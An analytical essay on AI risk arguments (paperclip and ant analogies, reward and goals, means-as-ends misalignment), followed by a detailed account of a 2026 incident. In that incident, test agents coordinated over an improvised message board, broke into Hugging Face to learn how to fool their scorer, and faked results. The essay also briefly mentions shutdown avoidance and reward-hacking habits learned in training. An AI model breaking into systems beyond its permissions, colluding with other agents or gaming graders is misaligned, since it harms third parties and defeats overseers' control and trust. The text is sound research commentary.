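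Conitzer tries other arrangements, and all of them have drawbacks. Humans who may only give advice can't explain a fungal disease to ants. Humans who may take only actions that ants would recognise can lead infected ants away from the colony but can't use a fungicide. Humans who treat the anthill as sacred fill other planets with laboratories to protect it, while the ants stay on Earth and never learn what a planet is. In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they could understand physics. It decides to send some ants away at close to the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop quickly.

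An ant aboard that spaceship would find the journey pointless, even though the humans were trying to give it what it wanted. The paperclip story leaves out this possibility, because its readers understand exactly what the machine is doing and merely dislike it. Conitzer also contrasts those readers, who can see the disaster coming, with the ants, who could never have foreseen an anteater farm or understood an explanation of one afterwards.

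Conitzer acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. Ants couldn't control humans, and humans and ants both evolved, whereas people build AI. He doesn't think these differences matter for his purpose. A more serious objection is that he assumes a gap in intelligence as wide as the one between ants and people. Humans have language and can learn ideas that none of their ancestors had, so with enough help they might be able to follow a superintelligence's reasons. Conitzer takes this objection seriously but doubts that anyone can be confident that humans could understand everything important. He cites quantum physics, which people still struggle to grasp intuitively after a century.

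### The analogies side by side

| Analogy | Thesis illustrated | Hidden assumption | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips on request | Both | The machine never has enough | Nobody would give it such a goal |
| Squiggles from training | Both | Training can leave a goal far from the intended one | The story gives no idea how often |
| Prime-numbered nests | Orthogonality | Moral values are like a taste in stones | Moral realists deny this |
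| The good driver | Orthogonality | Skill doesn't depend on the destination | Drivers learn on particular roads |
| Evolution and contraception | Orthogonality | Training resembles natural selection | Training changes a mind more directly |
| Ants and humans | Neither directly; it concerns instructions to a superior mind | AI will be as far above us as we are above ants | The gap may be much smaller |

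### Many goals, and never enough

People often object that a real mind, unlike the paperclip-maker, wants more than one thing. Bostrom partly agreed in 2003. He wrote that humans have so many competing drives and ideals that we may have no top goal, so his argument that an agent will protect its top goal need not apply to us. He recommended giving a superintelligence one clearly marked top goal, partly so that the argument would apply and a friendly machine would stay friendly. Developers don't write such a goal into the neural networks they train.

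The usual reply is that extra goals protect people only if some of them concern people. A machine that wanted paperclips, stamps and prime numbers would be no safer than one that wanted only paperclips. But suppose that training did leave a slight concern for humans. The male bird's remark about how little a correct nest would cost then becomes important. Let *x* be the share of all resources that a machine spends on paperclips, with the rest going to people, and suppose that it gives paperclips 99% of the weight. If its utility rises in proportion to what it spends, it maximises

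$$0.99x+0.01(1-x)$$

and it spends everything on paperclips. If each extra bit of spending matters less than the last, it might instead maximise

$$0.99\ln x+0.01\ln(1-x)$$

The best choice is then *x* = 0.99, which leaves 1% for people, or a billion stars in a galaxy of 100 billion.

So the outcome depends heavily on the assumption, built into the LessWrong definition, that the machine always wants more paperclips. The definition doesn't require the machine to find the best possible action, only to prefer whichever of the actions it has considered should lead to more paperclips. This answers the objection that no real computer could be a perfect maximiser, but not the objection that a real machine might eventually have enough paperclips. Even if most of a machine's wants could be satisfied, a single insatiable one might still be enough to ruin us, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's example of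 the cube-maker with many preferences, unless one of the satisfiable wants was for people to live well.

### Who would build it?

No sane company would tell a superintelligence to maximise paperclips, and the people who popularised the example agree. A company is much more likely to aim for something like helpfulness or happiness. Readers who notice this sometimes dismiss both the example and the whole worry about AI.

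Yudkowsky's version avoids the objection, because an AI can end up with a silly goal without anyone choosing it. But this version relies on a claim about training, and the story contains no evidence for that claim. A reader who finds the factory owner unbelievable can reasonably ask how often training goes so badly wrong, and answering that requires experiments.

### Pope's objection to the evolution analogy

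The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that natural selection has nothing to teach us about training AI. His *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) mainly disputes the prediction that AI will suddenly leap ahead in ability, as humans did, while methods for keeping it safe stop working. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly everything it has learned is lost when it dies. Pope estimates that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Humans found a way to pass on some of their learning through culture. Even if only one part in ten thousand survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. AI developers already spend most of their computing power on training the model itself, so he sees no similar untapped source of rapid progress for AI.

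Pope makes a similar argument about goals. Natural selection shaped people's wants only indirectly, by producing a brain with its own reward system, which makes no reference to spreading genes. Each brain then learns by itself. Someone who uses contraception today grew up in the modern world and learned from it, so Pope would compare her and her ancestors to two AIs trained on different data. He therefore doesn't see contraception as an example of a system that behaves well in training and badly afterwards. He thinks the way people learn values during their lives is a better guide than evolution, though he calls that a low bar.

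Other critics, quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, add that gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, can adjust every connection in a network, whereas natural selection can change only the genome. The review replies that chatbot training often has two levels too. Developers first train a reward model on people's judgements about which of two answers is better, then train the chatbot to score well with it. The reward model corresponds to the brain's reward system, and the chatbot's training to a person's lifetime of learning.

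This reply helps only a little. The reward model learns from human opinions about the very behaviour that developers want. Developers can also stop and correct the chatbot when it learns the wrong thing, whereas natural selection doesn't correct what a child learns while growing up. A better reply is that adjusting every connection doesn't amount to choosing a goal. Gradient descent adjusts the system according to its behaviour, so when two goals lead to the same behaviour, it has the same difficulty as Ruth's friends at the chess club.

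Pope's argument makes evolution a poor guide to how often, or how badly, training will go wrong. But natural selection still produced people who want things other than what it rewarded, so a process that rewards one result doesn't necessarily produce minds that want that result.

### Vivid stories as evidence

Pope explains his view by imagining a car company run by insane space clowns, who use landmines as hubcaps. The company's cars sometimes explode, but other manufacturers have nothing to learn from this, because they don't use landmines. The analogy is convincing only to someone who already accepts Pope's account of what natural selection did differently.

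Critics quoted in the *IABIED Book Review* compare the methods of Yudkowsky and Soares's book to theology. They say it reasons at length about beings nobody has observed and uses allegories where it should give definitions. The reviewer rightly points out that nobody can offer direct evidence about a superintelligence before one exists, but the critics also ask, reasonably, for predictions that people could test on nearer-term AI systems.

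Each detail added to a story makes it easier to picture but less likely to come true. If a story has six steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about a 26% chance (0.8⁶). A reader who agrees with every step may be much more confident than that. Defenders of the paperclip story can answer that the details don't matter, since any useless goal would do as well as paperclips and a machine could reach it by many routes. The chance that *some* such story comes true may indeed be far higher than the chance of any particular one, but a story about paperclips gives no way to estimate that overall chance.

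Adding more analogies doesn't strengthen the argument much either. One writer on AI risk blamed the confusion over paperclips on constant repetition, and recommended using several metaphors so that listeners who misunderstood one could correct themselves with another. This is good advice for explaining a claim. But the paperclip-maker, the birds and the driver all assume that what a mind can do is separate from what it wants, so a reader who finds all three convincing has still accepted only one argument.

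## Do trained AI systems have goals of this kind?

The squiggle story assumes that training can leave a system with a goal its developers never intended. Researchers have worked out some ways this could happen, and they now have a large, well-documented case to study, which involved several hundred AI agents in July 2026.

### Reward and wanting

It is tempting to think that a system trained with rewards must want reward. Turner, who proved the theorem about power-seeking, rejects this idea in *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay from 2022. In the simplest methods of reinforcement learning, the training program uses the reward to decide how to adjust the network after it acts:

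$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Here *θ* stands for the network's adjustable numbers, *π*<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *s*) is the probability the network gives to action *a* in situation *s*, *R* is the reward, and *α* controls the size of the adjustment. A positive reward makes the action more likely in similar situations. The network need not receive *R* as an input or represent it internally. Turner therefore thinks of reward as shaping a system's habits of thought rather than describing what the system will want.

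In one of his examples, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot is processing information about rubbish and bins, so the training strengthens its tendency to deal with them. If the robot later learns what the button does, it could seize it, but it has no reason to unless it already cares about button presses. If it cares about tidying up, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would gradually train the robot to press the button instead of tidying. The cube-maker kept its goal for the same reason.

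Training selects systems that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that these systems need not want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always goes along with reward. For example, if a robot gets reward only for reaching a certain place, and that place is the only red object around, training also favours robots that go to red objects.

Suppose a developer trains a delivery robot in 1,000 buildings to take parcels to the front desk, and every desk happens to be red. "Go to the desk" and "go to the red thing" earn the same reward, so training there can't favour either rule. In the next building, the desk is grey and there is a red fire extinguisher on the stairs. A robot that learned the second rule leaves the parcel by the extinguisher. If the developer had painted 50 of the desks grey, that rule would have lost reward in 50 buildings, and training would have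 weakened it. Varied training can therefore remove many unintended goals, but only if developers can guess what to vary, which is much harder for a goal like helpfulness than for finding a desk.

Turner allows that a system could want reward. Some people seem to care about pleasure for its own sake, and he expects capable machines to have some weaker desires of this kind. He also says that he did not try to analyse what happens when developers apply reinforcement learning to a language model, as they now do with chatbots. This gap is important because such a model learns from text full of exams, graders and people who cheat, so it can represent all of these before it receives its first reward.

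### When a means becomes an end

People's choices can also mislead a system about what they want. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) describe an assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may hate vegetables and eat them for her health. If she eats them for her health, an assistant that assumes she likes them will cook them more often, while one that understood her reason would look for healthier ice cream. This mistake is minor, but Marklund and colleagues show that in some circumstances even slightly confusing means with ends produces the worst possible result.

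Their model has three states, which we can picture as stages in a builder's work. Waiting for a job earns nothing, preparing for one costs 1, and finishing one earns a large sum *M*. After finishing, the builder must wait again, and each day there is only a small chance *ε* of a new job. He can also stay at the preparing stage for as long as he likes. Suppose that *M* is 100 and *ε* is 0.01. If he always moves on when he can, he waits for 100 days on average, prepares on the next and finishes on the one after, so he earns

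$$\frac{100-1}{102}\approx0.97$$

a day. Preparing is unpleasant in itself but valuable as a means, since it leads to 100 the next day.

Now suppose an AI takes over the business, and its training has slightly mixed up the two kinds of value. It maximises

$$\hat r=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V$$

where *r* is the true reward at each stage, *V* is the stage's long-run value, counting what it leads to, and *β* is the degree of confusion. With *β* at 5%, the numbers are roughly these:

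| Stage | True reward | Long-run value, compared with waiting | The AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preparing | −1 | 97 | 3.9 |
| Finishing | 100 | 99 | 100 |

The AI would give itself an average score of about 1.02 a day for working normally, but 3.9 a day for preparing. So it waits for its first job and then prepares for it forever, losing the owner 1 a day. With these figures, any confusion above about 2% has the same effect. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, the AI will get stuck this way if *M* is large enough and *ε* small enough.

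To the owner, this would look completely pointless. The AI would be very good at preparing and would never lay a brick.

The confusion could easily arise when a reward model learns from people's choices between short samples of behaviour. People judge a sample partly by what they expect to happen after it, but the standard method assumes that they judge only what happens in it. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose between single steps in this way, the method learns the long-run value instead of the reward, given unlimited data. With longer samples, it learns a mixture of the two.

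In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder to get a key. Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent with a reward learned from people, and it climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Finishing the level would have ended the game, but the agent could collect its learned reward on the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. It earns credit each time a patient resists the urge to wash for a minute. A cured patient would stop coming, so the AI earns the most credit by repeating the one-minute exercise forever.

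They even apply the idea to shutdown. Suppose people want a machine to switch itself off, and its training rewards it slightly for each step towards doing so. The machine may then stay on to keep taking such steps. Omohundro's chess robot also stayed on, but only because its goal was to play chess.

The theorem covers only the three-state model, and Marklund and colleagues think their definition of confusion is probably too strict to fit real training exactly. The effect also requires a goal that is hard to reach repeatedly and a means that is easy to repeat. A company would presumably notice if its therapist never cured anyone. The result still partly answers Thorstad, who doubted that goals which go slightly wrong in training would lead to disaster, because it shows that a small error in a goal can have a large effect on behaviour. In this model, though, the large effect is that a builder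 never builds, which is far less harmful than a machine disempowering humanity.

### One goal, many goals or hardly any

In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, objected to the hidden assumption that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it in a clean, calculating way (quoted in the online discussion *On the Adolescence of Technology*). He said Anthropic's researchers had found models to be far more psychologically complex, and that models inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations, or "personas". His objection led to an argument about the thought experiments in this field.

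Critics accused him of attacking a straw man, because instrumental convergence doesn't depend on a system having a single goal. A system with a hundred goals would still struggle to achieve most of them if someone switched it off. One participant in the discussion called the accusation false.

The criticism of Amodei seems unfair, since the best-known stories do feature the kind of machine he describes. But his critics are right that complexity alone doesn't make an AI safe. Caring about people could hold the pi machine back, but humanlike motives include ambition and spite as well as honesty and affection. Amodei warns of serious dangers in the same essay, so he can hardly have meant that complex models are harmless.

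Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, raises a more basic doubt in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She questions whether useful systems need to be goal-directed in the strong sense that the arguments require. Companies will want systems that get things done, but a system could act sensibly in most situations, plan ahead a little and be worth a lot of money without consistently steering the world towards any outcome. For example, an AI that handles complaints for a phone company might work hard to get one customer a refund without trying to maximise the number of refunds in the world.

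Since she wrote, developers have worked hard to make agents more persistent, because customers want them to finish long jobs. The weakest kind of goal-directedness therefore describes the leading systems poorly. But their persistence doesn't show that they have final goals of their own, since a system can keep working on an assigned task for a week and then start on an unrelated one.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will produce alien motives, and that a superintelligence with alien motives would be fatal. In his reply, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith grants that the motives may be alien but denies that disaster follows. He argues that people need an AI that follows instructions safely in the situations that matter, not one whose values are good enough for it to run the universe. For example, a robot that delivers parcels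 to desks because it likes red things will deliver them correctly as long as all the desks are red.

This is a much easier target than a perfect copy of human values. It is still difficult because a very capable system might one day have a real opportunity to take control, and developers can't safely recreate that opportunity to find out how the system would behave.

### The Hugging Face incident

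Evidence about present systems comes mostly from small, contrived tests, such as the one in which language models tampered with a chess game. In some shutdown tests, models have also tried to avoid being switched off. Evidence from ordinary use and accidents is harder to collect, though The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, which evaluates AI systems, had documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of test environments or faking results.

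By far the best-documented case began on 7 July 2026, when OpenAI started running tens of thousands of AI agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, and many of the agents were given one of these programs.

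*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. An agent with an impossible task found a place to leave a message that other agents could read, and asked for ideas. About 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI hadn't intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

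Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without solving it, so they did not need Hugging Face to find their flags. However, they had read a paper about the test and believed that an automatic scorer would check how they got the flag and fail them for cheating. They hoped to find clues on Hugging Face's servers about how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

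The investigators had the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. They used AI to classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when recruitment peaked. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
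| To obtain shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| To explore and see what turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of them, information about the scorer or access to its code seemed to be the main reason. These figures are rough because the investigators had no time to check the sorting carefully. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and found that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also reports the limit on dates.

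The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test checked only whether the flag was correct, so they could have passed days earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents broke into another company's systems without improving their scores.

### Were the agents reasoning about means and ends?

Much of this looks like instrumental convergence. Agents working on different programs sought login details, internet access, shared tools and information, none of which was part of any task. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped thinking about their own tasks and begun seeking capabilities that might be useful to the group. The agents could often explain why. Wijk and colleagues quote one that noted the break-in was outside the intended scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it".

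But all these agents were trying to pass the same test, so their shared interest in the scorer isn't evidence for the convergence thesis, which predicts that agents with very different final goals would want the same things. Some also had no clear idea of how the break-in would help. The agent that became a leading coordinator of the attack hoped that other agents' old records might contain something new.

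Self-preservation, the first item on Bostrom's list, was sometimes absent. The group needed agents to finish early or risk crashing so that it could learn more about the scorer. Many volunteered, though they would probably fail their own tasks as a result. Some had little to lose, because they had already seen their flag by improper means and believed they had no chance of passing. One agent with plenty of working time left hesitated, then wrote that its own prospects were probably near zero and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Others shared discoveries that they knew would not benefit them, which an agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to do.

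The agents' preoccupation with the scorer is some evidence against Turner's view. They thought explicitly about how someone would grade them, which is close to the reward-seeking he expected to be a minor motive. The evidence isn't conclusive, because his essay left out systems built from language models, and agents that cared above all about their own grades would not have sacrificed those grades for strangers.

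### Habits from training

OpenAI reviewed its records to find out where the behaviour came from. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. During training, the agent found a way to access the original, copied it, and received a high reward. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, using a website that offered no way to set the time. It took control of the machine and changed the time, and training rewarded that too.

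This kind of prying became more common over one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. Unauthorised messages between agents did not become much more common overall, but serious cases, such as sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes they carried this habit over to tasks they were supposed to do alone.

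This fits Turner's general picture of reward very well. Training rewarded prying and sharing because they had worked, and the agents kept doing both when neither could raise their scores. It also resembles the builder who never stops preparing, since getting into other computers started as a means and some agents seem to have pursued it without much thought about where it led. However, OpenAI only observed two kinds of behaviour increase during training, and did not compare a model trained with those rewards to one trained without them.

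The agents' behavior could come from both habit and instrumental reasoning. They divided up work over several days and changed plans when something failed, which no fixed routine could produce. Training that rewards a system for getting around every obstacle may well strengthen both its ability to reason about means and its readiness to use whatever means it finds.

### Imitation

Some of the messages read like a film script. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board," wrote one agent when it found the others. Agents called themselves a swarm or a collective, asked one another to accept "permadeath", and pressured volunteers who wavered. Human writing contains many stories about hackers, hive minds and noble sacrifices, and a model trained on it might continue such a story once a few messages had started one.

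This would support Amodei's claim that models draw on humanlike motives and characters. It would also explain why "peers doing it" seemed a good enough reason to continue, since people say much the same when they join in something they know is wrong. Wijk and colleagues could not test this explanation because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how training produced the behaviour. The behaviour could do harm even if the explanation is right, since an agent playing a hacker can still break into a real server.

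The agents' moral behaviour was similarly mixed. They generally understood that OpenAI had not authorised the attack, which makes their conduct worse than in the chess study, where a model might have thought that changing the files was allowed. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. When another agent suggested emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, a third vetoed the idea as manipulative. The group dropped it but continued to attack Hugging Face. A few refused to join, and OpenAI quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical". In about 1,300 records, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

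Nearly all of these agents were copies of one network, so it seems very unlikely that a single final goal in the network decided what each of them did. Whether a copy attacked Hugging Face or left it alone must have depended partly on its task and what it had just read.

### An artificial situation

OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier, and the circumstances were unusual. The agents' official job was hacking, they had far more time than OpenAI's customers can buy, and the test ran without many of the safeguards on OpenAI's public products. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved were 22% of the 898 tasks in total, but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to take part.

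After the incident, OpenAI ran preliminary experiments in which a model had the instructions and software that customers normally get. The model attacked systems outside its task less than a hundredth as often as before. This is evidence against a fixed desire to break into things. A machine that wanted titanium cubes for their own sake would still want them if its opening instructions changed, although it might hide this if it thought someone was watching.

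The artificial conditions explain why the agents got stuck, but not why they responded by attacking another company. A person with an impossible exam question usually leaves it blank. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping, which suggests that its earlier training hadn't taught them to do so reliably. Impossible tasks won't be rare outside tests either, since customers often ask for things that can't be done. If the hundredfold reduction applied evenly to the 700 agents that joined the attack, seven would still have joined, and one agent was enough to start the message board.
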